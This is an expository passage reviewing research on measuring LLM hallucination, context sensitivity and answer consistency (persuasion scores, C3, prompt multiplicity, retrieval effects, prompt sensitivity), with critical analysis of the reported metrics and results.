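Suppose half of the contexts make a model answer "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Averaged over the contexts, each answer has a probability of 50%. Every context has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, so the question's susceptibility is also about 0.37 nats. Persuasion scores are never negative, so shifts in opposite directions cannot cancel.

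Du and colleagues tested six open models from the Pythia family on 122 kinds of question, such as the official language of a country. In every model, contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than contexts that did not, for at least 95% of the kinds of open question. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, context influenced answers about real subjects significantly less than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds. A model should behave roughly this way, relying more on the context when it has learned less about the subject.

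The scores measure how much an answer changes, not whether it moves toward the document's claim. A context can score highly by moving the model to an answer that is neither its original one nor the document's. Du and colleagues checked whether contexts scored higher when the model adopted their claims, and found a significant difference for 59% of open question types but only 34% of yes-or-no question types. They also approximated each answer by the probabilities of its first piece of text, which is a problem when two answers begin the same way.

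A later paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), adapts the persuasion score to study how a document's influence on a model depends on the kind of fact. It reports that documents influenced models least on facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is unfortunate, because a model needs documents most for facts that have changed since its training.

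### The same document under different instructions

More recent models follow documents very readily, unless the prompt instructs them not to. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence before each of 450 questions, mostly about creative works. For example, a sentence naming David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock* preceded a question about who directed it (Gus Trikonis). In a further test on 100 questions, the prompt instructed the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

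| Model | No instruction | After its own earlier answer | "Use only the document" | "Use your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction made a very large difference, so a figure for how far a model "trusts documents" means little without the prompt. The instruction also determines which behaviour is a fault. A model that answers "David Nutter" when told to use only the document is faithful, although the answer is false. When the prompt told Llama and DeepSeek to rely on their own knowledge, they clearly failed, giving the false answer in over half of cases. With no instruction, the right behaviour is debatable, so an evaluator needs the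 kind of declared conflict policy that Liu and colleagues recommend.

A model that keeps its original answer may also be wrong. Without any document, the models answered only 40% (DeepSeek) to 62% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. When a model rejected the false sentence, it often returned to a different false answer. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately from how often a model follows a document.

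### Earlier turns and longer contexts

The "own earlier answer" column comes from a two-turn conversation in which the model's original answer appears as its reply to the question. The user then writes that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and asks again. Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer about 14 percentage points less often than they did without the earlier turn. Both switched least often on well-known subjects. Claude switched on 95% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 72% of questions about those with the most.

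The way a model is shown its earlier answer can also affect whether it adopts a false one. When a single message reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer and then gave the false sentence, it adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time, almost as often as with no reminder. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem to treat such a reminder as the user's claim, not as their own commitment. The evidence for this is limited because only the two-turn version warned that the new source disagreed, and the warning itself may have made the models more suspicious. The single-message reminder did make a difference for Llama and DeepSeek, which adopted the false answer 70.0% and 80.2% of the time, down from 84.7% and 96.0% with no reminder.

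DeepSeek's results show why the third category, "neither", is needed. In the two-turn test, DeepSeek followed the document in 53% of cases, kept its original answer in about 21%, and gave neither answer in about 26%, often by hedging. An evaluator who counted every failure to follow the document as keeping the original answer would report about 47% for that category instead of 21%.

Resistance looks like a virtue here because all the documents were false. If they had been true, the same resistance would have produced errors. A model's own earlier answer is not new evidence, so having already answered should not make the model harder to correct. A fair test should include both true and false documents, so that a model can't score well by always rejecting them or always accepting them.

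One earlier answer and one added sentence are also much less context than a conversation of fifty turns or a document of a hundred pages. Jeripity Venkata did not test answers that the user proposed, hedged answers or repeated reinforcement. To measure the effect of length, an evaluator could keep one relevant sentence fixed and surround it with more and more neutral text. If the model used the sentence less often as the text grew, the cause would be length or distraction, because the relevant information would be the same.

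### Cross-Contextual Consistency

Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, measures only the effect of neutral context. Wu and colleagues compare it to cross-examining a witness, whose answer is more credible if it stays the same under different lines of questioning. They put a short sentence in front of a question and check whether the model's answers change. One question asks which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and one prefix is a statement that artists can release an EP in any year of their career.

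GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the prefixes, which had to meet three conditions:

- **Topic alignment:** the prefix stays within the broad subject or skill that the question tests. Another model, Qwen3-8B, saw only the prefixes and assigned about 96% of them to the right one of six broad areas.
- **Content neutrality:** the prefix does not reveal, support or contradict the answer. On a set of statistics questions, the number of correct answers with and without prefixes differed by about zero on average in 26 models.
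- **Non-trivial variation:** the prefixes differ from each other in meaning. Wu and colleagues rejected any new prefix that was too similar to an existing one, using a threshold based on the similarity of known paraphrases.

The neutrality check is the weakest of the three. It covers one of the six benchmarks and, as Wu and colleagues accept, does not prove that every prefix is neutral. The average change could also be zero if half of the prefixes hinted at the right answer and the other half at a wrong one.

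For a question x and a set of prefixes E, the score is

C3(x; E) = 1 − D(P(Y | x), P_E(Y | x)).

P(Y | x) is the distribution of answers to the question alone, and P_E(Y | x) is the average of the distributions that the prefixes produce. D is a distance between the two, scaled from 0 to 1. A C3 of 1 means the prefixes make no difference on average.

The main version of C3 uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For short answers, its square is

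MMD² = A(original) + A(prefixed) − 2A(across),

and C3 is 1 − MMD²/2. A(original) is the share of agreeing pairs among the answers without a prefix, which is the ordinary self-consistency score. A(prefixed) is the same share for the answers with a prefix, and A(across) is the share of agreeing pairs with one answer from each group. If a model always answers "Sydney" alone and always "Melbourne" with a prefix, MMD² is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 and C3 is 0. If only half of the prefixed answers switch to "Melbourne", MMD² is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 and C3 is 0.75. For long answers, a measure of similarity in meaning can replace exact agreement.

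Wu and colleagues collected 30 answers to each question without a prefix and 30 with prefixes, at a temperature of 1. Their estimates stabilized after about 20 answers. They tested 16 main models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, on six benchmarks. They ran 10 more models, including GPT-5, only on the statistics questions, mostly because of cost.

### How well C3 predicts correct answers

C3 doesn't use reference answers, but Wu and colleagues tested whether it could predict which questions a model answers correctly. They counted a question as correct if at least half of the model's answers to it were correct. The table gives C3's average AUROC over the 16 models, alongside the scores for agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt and agreement between answers to paraphrased prompts.

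| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated sampling | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 |

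C3 has the highest average on all six benchmarks, but its lead varies, and on the statistics questions no method is much better than guessing. C3 also has the lowest calibration error on every benchmark. On SimpleQA Verified, for example, its error is 0.166, compared with 0.393 for repeated sampling.

C3 scores below at least one other method on two of the 24 average results that Wu and colleagues report. Both are areas under a precision-recall curve, which measures how many of the answers a method picks out belong to the group it is looking for. For detecting wrong answers in biographies, C3 scores 0.701, below repeated sampling (0.731) and paraphrasing (0.716). For detecting right answers to statistics questions, it scores 0.530, below the models' stated confidence (0.594). The biography result matters more for hallucination, because an evaluator would want to use C3 to find false text.

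C3's average lead over repeated sampling also does not hold for every model. On SimpleQA Verified, C3 has a higher AUROC for ten models, the same for one and a lower one for five, including GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models. More than a quarter of its total lead comes from the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. Repeated sampling might work just as well for the stronger models, and it needs no prefixes.

A more serious problem is that the differences between the paraphrasing and repeated-sampling results are more regular than separate experiments would normally produce. On SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrasing is exactly 0.020 lower for all 16 models, and the calibration error is exactly 0.015 higher. On SimpleQA Verified, the gap varies between models, but for each model it is the same size on all four measures, to within rounding. Until someone explains this regularity, the figures are poor evidence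 that C3 beats paraphrasing.

The choice of prefixes seems to matter less than the three conditions suggest. When Wu and colleagues used prefixes from the much smaller Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA Verified, the AUROC rose slightly to 0.833. Random web text, chosen without regard to the question's topic, gave 0.801, still just above repeated sampling. Calibration was worse with both, at 0.235 and 0.247. An evaluator who only wants to rank answers could therefore use prefixes from a small model or from random web text.

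### What the formula misses

C3 compares the original answers with an average over all the prefixes, so opposite shifts can cancel. Suppose a model without a prefix answers "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally often. If half of the prefixes raise the probability of "Canberra" to 90% and the other half lower it to 10%, the average is still 50%. The distance is then zero and C3 is 1, although every prefix changed the model's answers. A model that picks at random from the same ten names, with or without a prefix, also has a C3 of about 1, even though at least nine in ten of its answers are wrong.

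Wu and colleagues' detailed method for MMD has both problems, because it pools the answers to all the prefixed prompts before comparing them with the originals. They also tested a simpler version, cross-comparison, which uses only A(across), the share of pairs that agree when one answer is taken from each group. This version penalises the guesser. On SimpleQA Verified, its AUROC is 0.813, close to the main version's 0.823.

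The next table applies four measures to five hypothetical models. The figures follow from the formulas, and susceptibility is calculated over the prefixes only.

| Behaviour | Self-consistency without a prefix | C3 with MMD | Cross-comparison | Susceptibility (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses among ten names, whatever the prefix | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
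| Splits evenly between two answers, whatever the prefix | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Splits evenly alone, but prefixes push it in opposite directions | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Gives one answer alone and another with any prefix | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-comparison mixes the effect of context with ordinary randomness, so it gives 0.5 both to the model that prefixes push in opposite directions and to the one they don't affect. Susceptibility separates the effect of context from randomness, but it does not detect when a model switches to the same new answer after every prefix, which C3 does. Susceptibility and C3 therefore cover different parts of context sensitivity. To measure both parts, an evaluator could compute the distance between the original answers and those for each prefix separately, then average the distances. With squared distances, this average equals the shift that C3 detects plus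 the spread between prefixes that C3 does not detect.

Estimating the effect of a particular prefix would take more than one answer. Wu and colleagues describe generating 30 prefixes for each question and collecting 30 prefixed answers, which suggests one answer per prefix. Collecting ten answers per prefix would require 300 answers per question, although an evaluator could use fewer prefixes.

The MMD formula is also hard to reconcile with some of the published results. On SimpleQA Verified, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence has a calibration error of 0.867. Models usually overstate their confidence, which cannot exceed 100%, so at most about 13% of its answers can be right. Its calibration error is 0.186 for repeated sampling and 0.052 for C3, so its average self-consistency can be at most about 0.32 and its average C3 at most about 0.19. But with a self-consistency of 0.32, the formula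 cannot give an average C3 below 0.34, even if every prefix led to the same entirely different answer.

A looser test of whether two answers match, or a different way of scaling the distance, might explain the discrepancy. The low values look more like those that cross-comparison would produce. If cross-comparison did produce them, C3's good results on SimpleQA Verified may come from detecting ordinary guessing, which repeated sampling also detects, as well as the effect of context.

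Even a corrected C3 would measure only whether a model wrongly changes its answer after a neutral prefix, not whether it ignores relevant context. A model that ignored everything before the question would get a perfect score on neutral prefixes, but it would also ignore a document that corrected its answer. C3 therefore needs to be reported alongside a test with relevant context.

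## What does measuring correctness and consistency together show?

A benchmark that uses one prompt per question can only show whether each answer is right. Ganesh and colleagues ask each question with many prompts that should all lead to the same answer, and record both whether the model is right and whether its answer changes. They use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where several prompts produce about the same overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

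The idea comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) reports that models of nearly equal accuracy can make conflicting predictions about the same person. In one dataset on violent reoffending, such models disagreed about 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained 100 simple models on different samples of the same criminal records. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they were split over another. With only one model, both predictions would have looked equally definite. Ganesh and colleagues vary the prompt instead of the training data, and take their measures of ambiguity from the 2019 paper and self-consistency from Cooper and colleagues.

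### Three classes instead of two

Ambiguity describes a whole benchmark, while self-consistency describes a single question. If G(pᵢ(x)) is the option that model G chooses for question x with prompt pᵢ, then

SC(x) = P[G(pᵢ(x)) = G(pⱼ(x))],

the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same option. Ganesh and colleagues set a threshold of 0.8. A question that reaches it is either consistently correct or a persistent error, depending on the answer. A question below it counts as randomness, even if some of the answers are right.

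Ten prompts make 45 pairs of answers. If nine answers agree and one differs, 36 pairs agree, which exactly meets the 0.8 threshold, so the question passes. If the answers split eight to two, 29 pairs agree (28 in the larger group and one in the smaller), which gives 0.64, and the question fails. The threshold therefore allows one differing answer in ten. It also allows two in 20 and five in 50, so it always requires about 90% of the answers to be the same.

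A hypothetical benchmark of five questions shows how the measures relate.

| Answers under ten prompts | Self-consistency | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Right ten times | 1 | Consistently correct |
| Right nine times, wrong once | 0.80 | Consistently correct |
| Right eight times, the same wrong answer twice | 0.64 | Randomness |
| The same wrong answer nine times, right once | 0.80 | Persistent error |
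| Five different wrong answers, twice each | 0.11 | Randomness |

Average accuracy is 56%, but the model is consistently correct on only 40% of the questions. Ambiguity is 80% because four of the five questions get more than one answer. Two of those four still pass the threshold, so ambiguity does not imply randomness.

Ganesh and colleagues repeated their analysis with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 and report that the main patterns held. The check at 0.7 is weaker than it looks for a benchmark with ten prompts, because no split of ten answers gives a score between 0.65 and 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 therefore cannot change how any question is classified.

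Even a right answer can count as randomness under these rules, because a benchmark's wording is only one of many that people might use. If a model gives the right answer to that wording but not to others, its score includes a fact that many users would not get. Ganesh and colleagues say that such an answer deserves as much caution as a wrong answer that depends on the prompt.

That goes a little too far, because the model in the table gets the third question right for 80% of users and the fifth for none, yet both count as randomness. Asking each question in several wordings and taking the most common answer would give the right answer to the third but not to the fifth. An evaluator could keep the three classes and avoid this problem by also reporting the average accuracy within the randomness class.

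### Different harms and remedies

Randomness confuses users and lets them pick the answer they prefer, while persistent errors spread the same misinformation to everyone who asks. Developers can catch much of the randomness by measuring uncertainty, for example with semantic entropy, but this misses persistent errors. For those, Ganesh and colleagues suggest checking answers against outside sources or filtering unreliable material from the training data.

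Later results support giving persistent errors a different remedy from unstable answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately, then tested them on 1,502 multiple-choice questions, each in four option orders. When the most common answer changed with the order, accuracy was about 44%. Average stated confidence on these questions was 85% for the original model and 51% and 62% for two trained versions. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, all the measures of confidence stayed between 65% and 89%, so the trained models remained overconfident in their persistent errors.

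*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. Agents that behaved the same way on repeated runs were usually more accurate. On the hardest tasks, though, the pattern reversed for three of the four models, and 52 of the 61 consistent cases were marked wrong. About 70% of those 52 seem to have been real errors rather than marking faults. These results are partly due to the researchers defining hard tasks as those on which the models did badly. Even so, consistency is least reliable as a sign of accuracy on the hardest tasks, where people most need one.

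Researchers do not agree on why some errors persist. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that persistent errors come from myths or partial truths the model learned from its training data, and that randomness comes from guessing or uncertainty. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) similarly divides hallucinations into "stubborn" and "transient" ones, and attributes the transient ones to missing knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead attributes the persistent ones to absent or inaccessible knowledge. It also calls persistent errors "confabulations", the word Farquhar and colleagues use for arbitrary errors.

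Ganesh and colleagues mostly avoid this dispute by classifying only the answers. The user gets the same conflicting answers whether the model "knows" a fact but fails to produce it or is guessing. Classifying answers makes the classes easy to measure, but a developer cannot tell from the class alone what to repair.

### Results from 16 models

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models from six families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They took the option with the highest probability, after adjusting for length, as each model's answer, so random sampling should not explain any of the changes.

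They focus on three benchmarks. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and they asked each one after 50 different orderings of the same six worked examples. Med-HALT contains medical questions, and they shuffled the answer options 20 times. In Wiki-FACTOR, the model picks the factually correct continuation of a Wikipedia text, and they used ten automatic paraphrases. The table gives average accuracy followed by ambiguity for the largest or newest model in each family, plus Llama2-13B-Chat.

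| Model | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% / 22.9% | 45.7% / 42.0% | 29.0% / 52.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 20.3% / 19.6% | 42.9% / 38.6% | 28.2% / 50.1% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2% / 18.4% | 35.1% / 37.3% | 28.5% / 56.4% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% / 23.4% | 43.6% / 41.4% | 28.3% / 50.0% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 33.0% / 21.8% | 50.3% / 47.1% | 34.8% / 60.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 39.3% / 17.1% | 48.4% / 42.3% | 34.6% / 31.0% |

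The two Llama models are almost equally accurate on Med-HALT, and their accuracy varies little with the order of the options, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points for Llama2-13B-Chat and 0.23 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. But Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to 60.5% of the questions at least once, compared with 31.0% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy stays level because, when the order changes, a model gets roughly as many questions newly right as newly wrong.

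The lower ambiguity partly reflects wrong answers that stayed the same. Llama3-8B-Instruct gave one unchanging answer to 69.0% of the questions, but its average accuracy was 34.6%, so its unchanging answers were correct for at most 34.6% of all questions. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer in all 20 orders to at least 34% of the questions. For Llama2-13B-Chat, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5%. A hospital that chose the newer model for its stability would probably get fewer contradictory answers but more errors that repeated questioning cannot expose.

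On TruthfulQA, each of the 16 models gave the same wrong answer under all 50 orderings to more than 43% of the questions. Ganesh and colleagues classify most errors on this benchmark as persistent. On Med-HALT they classify a far larger share as randomness, and on Wiki-FACTOR they find a mixture of the two. They also report that models with accuracies of 25–30% on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT were consistently correct on only about 15–20% of the questions.

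Individual answers illustrate the classes. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the civil rights movement, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing Rosa Parks. The answer key names Claudette Colvin, who refused nine months earlier but is much less famous. When asked who won the 2032 presidential election, the same model switched between "I have no comment" and Donald Trump. Most of its randomness on Med-HALT involved numbers. For example, when asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, it chose one, two, three and four at different times.

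Some of the persistent errors may be errors in the benchmark. One TruthfulQA question asks for Americans who won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Richard Feynman and Albert Michelson are marked correct in the answer key, but the model's choice of Feynman and Enrico Fermi is marked wrong, although Michelson and Fermi both came to the United States from Europe. A Med-HALT question asks for a diagnosis from a photograph that the model never receives. When the key is wrong, a model that consistently gives the right answer is scored as having a persistent error, so evaluators should check the key before trying to correct the model.

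### Comparing one benchmark with another

Ambiguity can only rise as an evaluator adds prompts. The three benchmarks used 10, 20 and 50 prompts. Suppose a model has an independent 5% chance of deviating from its usual answer under each prompt. The chance of at least one deviation in r prompts is 1 − 0.95ʳ. The table compares this probability with the chance that the question falls below the 0.8 threshold.

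| Prompts | Chance of counting toward ambiguity | Chance of counting as randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 8% |
| 50 | 92% | 4% |

The same behaviour would produce an ambiguity of 40% on one benchmark and 92% on another. Self-consistency is much less affected, because the chance that two random prompts produce the same answer is about 0.90 regardless of the number of prompts. The share of randomness changes a little, since an estimate from ten answers is noisier than one from 50, but it is far better than ambiguity for comparing benchmarks.

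Correcting for the number of prompts strengthens the finding that answers on TruthfulQA are stable, because TruthfulQA had the most prompts and still had the lowest ambiguity, between 14% and 23% across the 16 models. Wiki-FACTOR had an ambiguity of 37–48% with only ten prompts. With 20, its ambiguity would probably have been higher, perhaps higher than Med-HALT's.

A harder problem is that each benchmark was varied in a different way. Reordering six worked examples, the variation used for TruthfulQA, may disturb a model less than reordering the options or rewording the question. If so, TruthfulQA would look stable whatever its questions were about. Ganesh and colleagues attribute the stability to the benchmark's focus on widespread myths, which is plausible, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. An evaluator could separate them by applying all the variations to the same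 questions.

The mixture also makes inconsistency hard to separate from context sensitivity, because only the changes to the worked examples test context sensitivity. The framework therefore covers all three faults to some extent, but it never reports inconsistency and context sensitivity separately for the same questions. Ganesh and colleagues did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so a changed answer may reflect a changed question rather than a fault.

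Ganesh and colleagues found similar patterns on two of the other five benchmarks, the general-knowledge sets HotpotQA and TriviaQA-Indic, but far more erratic results on the remaining three. On TrueFalse, a set of statements to classify as true or false, eight of the older models had 49–54% accuracy, about the same as guessing, and 98–100% ambiguity. Llama3-8B-Instruct reached 92.8% accuracy with 12.8% ambiguity. But the researchers drew the worked examples in the prompts from the benchmark, so a prompt could occasionally include the answer to its own question.

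On FEVER, another benchmark with two possible verdicts on each claim, Bloom-7.1B's accuracy was 50.0% and its ambiguity only 0.6%. It probably gave the same verdict to almost every claim, whatever the examples. If so, about half of its answers would count as consistently correct even though it hardly distinguished true claims from false ones. Evaluators should therefore report how often a model chooses each option on tests with two options.

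### What retrieval does to consistency

Retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to reduce hallucinations, uses a search program to find relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Ganesh and colleagues tried this on Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER, using paraphrased prompts for both. The search program, BM25, looked for Wikipedia passages that shared words with the prompt.

Retrieval made many more answers consistently correct. It also moved questions between the two kinds of failure, more often from persistent errors to randomness than the reverse. Ganesh and colleagues suspected that different wordings of the same question were retrieving different documents. To test this, they calculated document ambiguity, the share of questions for which at least one paraphrase retrieved a different document.

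The evidence that changing documents cause randomness is strong on Wiki-FACTOR. The document changed for 24–29% of consistently correct answers, 42–46% of persistent errors and 69–75% of random answers. On FEVER, it changed for 80–92% of consistently correct answers and 88–95% of random ones, and for two models the figure was higher for consistently correct answers. Changing documents may still cause some of the randomness on FEVER, but they can't explain much of the difference between the classes.

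A shift from persistent error to randomness can be an improvement. One Wiki-FACTOR text is about a bar owner called Tarracino, who retired in 1989. Without retrieval, a Llama model almost always chose a continuation that said 1992, and its self-consistency was 0.82. With retrieval, it chose the right year whenever the retrieved document contained it, and self-consistency fell to 0.45. These scores are consistent with splits of ten to one and six to five across eleven prompts, presumably the original and its ten paraphrases, so the model went from nearly always wrong to right about half the time.

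In another example, the model was already choosing the right answer before retrieval, that a boxing coach had trained the Croatian national team. The text contained little that the search program could use, so different paraphrases retrieved very different documents, some of them irrelevant. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.49, and the model sometimes chose a wrong answer. Both questions moved into the randomness class, but retrieval helped with one and did harm with the other, so the class a question starts in matters as much as the class it ends in.

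Searching by meaning, rather than by exact words as BM25 does, doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers from Capital One and the University of Maryland used a search program that compares meanings to retrieve five documents for each paraphrase. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of documents in both, divided by the number in either. Two sets of five that share two documents score 2/8, or 25%, and two that share three score 3/7, or 43%. The average overlap on six benchmarks was only 27–52%.

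They then gave Llama-3.1-8B the same documents for every paraphrase of a question. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a judge model's consistency score rose from 77.8 to 88.5 out of 100. Scores on the other benchmarks rose by 9 to 22 points. No score reached 100, although the documents were now identical and the model did not sample its answers randomly, so the wording was still affecting the model directly. An evaluator of a retrieval system can use this method to measure how much inconsistency comes from the search and how much from the model.

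### Newer models and free text

Ganesh and colleagues first presented their framework at a workshop in 2025. They tested models from 2021 to 2024, and used only multiple-choice questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) partly address these limits in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They gave paraphrased questions on facts and mathematics to 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered in their own words, and the researchers always used each model's most likely output. Automatic checks rejected any paraphrase that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators reviewed a sample of the paraphrases that passed and agreed that 92–98% of them kept the meaning.

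Average accuracy over the paraphrases was again usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, but up to 47% of the questions received different grades for different wordings, such as right for one and wrong for another. In the clearest case, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 16.9% both when the researchers used the grade for the original wording and when they used the most common grade for each question across all wordings. Yet the two grades differed on 23% of the questions.

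Better models were more stable, especially on questions that were easy for them. GPT-4.1's grade changed on 8% of the problems in MATH-500, where it was 94% accurate, but on 30% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, where it was 38% accurate. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models and those that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated inconsistency.

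Faghih and colleagues also compare how often a model is right for every wording of a question with how often it is right for at least one. They call the difference a reliability gap and interpret right answers to only some wordings as knowledge that the model cannot always retrieve. This interpretation is more optimistic than calling such answers random, but it is hard to prove because a model that guesses is more likely to get at least one wording right as the number of wordings grows.

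As a remedy, they asked models to paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering, hoping to recover the hidden knowledge. The share of right answers rose for six of seven models, but for most of them wrong answers rose much more. For the weaker models, the method mostly turned abstentions into hallucinations. GPT-3.5 went from 9% right and 40% wrong to 12% right and 68% wrong, because it abstained far less often. GPT-4.1 did better. Its share of right answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with hardly any more wrong ones.

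Tests of still newer models often use questions too easy to reveal much. A model can change its answer only if it is wrong at least once, so its ambiguity cannot exceed the sum of its error rates under the different prompts. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with three sets of instructions. It got 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.4% of them wrong, so its ambiguity was at most 4%. Two small models trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning answered only 57–63% of the same questions correctly, so their answers could change far more often.

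The same limit applies to *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which describes a test of four models on 100 medical exam questions before and after shuffling the answer options. GPT-5.5 went from 94 right to 98. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 96 right both times, but one right answer became wrong and one wrong answer became right. These changes are small only because the models made so few mistakes in either order.

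A model can score well and still be affected by the order of the answer options. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a large collection of medical benchmarks and found that option order affected small models most. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, which had the third-best overall result on the tasks with checkable answers but was also among the models most affected by order.

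None of these later tests sorts a current model's free-text answers into all three classes. Faghih and colleagues come closest, but for factual questions they record only whether each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. A model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would get the same result as one that alternated between Sydney and Melbourne, because both would always be wrong. For mathematics, they also ran a version that distinguishes between different wrong numbers. An evaluator could do the same for facts by grouping answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, then applying the 0.8 threshold and checking the largest group against the answer key. The result would depend on a judge model's grouping as well as its grading, so the evaluator would have to check both.

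## How can the effects of model, prompt and chance be told apart?

Two tests of a chatbot may give different hallucination rates because they use different models, prompts or questions. Even the same test can give a different result when someone repeats it. The right fix depends on what caused the difference. Rewriting a prompt is usually easier than replacing a model, but neither will help if the difference is due to chance.

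### Prompt Sensitivity and Model Variability

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, try to separate hallucinations caused by the prompt from those caused by the model. They put the same questions to several models in several styles of prompt and record the hallucination rate for each combination. Prompt Sensitivity (PS) is the average distance between a model's rate under each of n prompts and its own mean:

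PS = (1/n) Σ |H(pᵢ, M) − H̄(M)|.

H(pᵢ, M) is the hallucination rate of model M with prompt pᵢ, and H̄(M) is its average over the prompts. A model with rates of 10%, 20% and 30% under three prompts has a mean of 20%, so its PS is (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 6.7 percentage points, written as 0.067. Model Variability (MV) is the same calculation for one prompt across m models:

MV = (1/m) Σ |H(p, Mⱼ) − H̄(p)|.

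Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, had already proposed an index of prompt sensitivity, but PS applies the idea to hallucination rates.

The two scores define four categories. Hallucinations are "prompt-dominant" if PS is high and MV is low, "model-dominant" if MV is high and PS is low, "mixed-origin" if both are high, and "unclassified" if both are low. Anh-Hoang and colleagues attribute the unclassified ones to noise. The cut-offs between high and low are the medians of the tested models, 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV.

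They tested five open models with five prompt styles: a bare question, a question after worked examples, an instruction to be factually correct, a request to reason step by step, and a deliberately vague or misleading version. The table gives the main results.

| Model | Average hallucination rate | PS | MV | Published category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
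| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed-origin |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed-origin |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed-origin |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

Median cut-offs can only classify models relative to one another. If all the scores halved, both medians would halve too, and every label would stay the same. With five models, each median is the middle model's score. Gwen is the middle model for both medians, so its label depends on whether "high" includes the cut-off itself. Mistral is below both medians, which should make it "unclassified", but Anh-Hoang and colleagues call it mixed-origin. Mistral's PS is only 0.001 below the cut-off, and the reported standard deviation seems to be about 0.007, so a repeat of the experiment could easily put it above.

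Model Variability (MV) describes a set of models. Its formula gives one number for each prompt, yet the published results give one for each model. Perhaps Anh-Hoang and colleagues averaged each model's distance from the others, but a distance doesn't show which model is better. DeepSeek has the highest MV and the lowest hallucination rate, so its high MV may only mean that it did better than the rest. MV also doesn't detect errors that all the models share. If five models repeated the same myth under every prompt, PS and MV would both be zero, and these errors would count as noise under the framework even though they are persistent.

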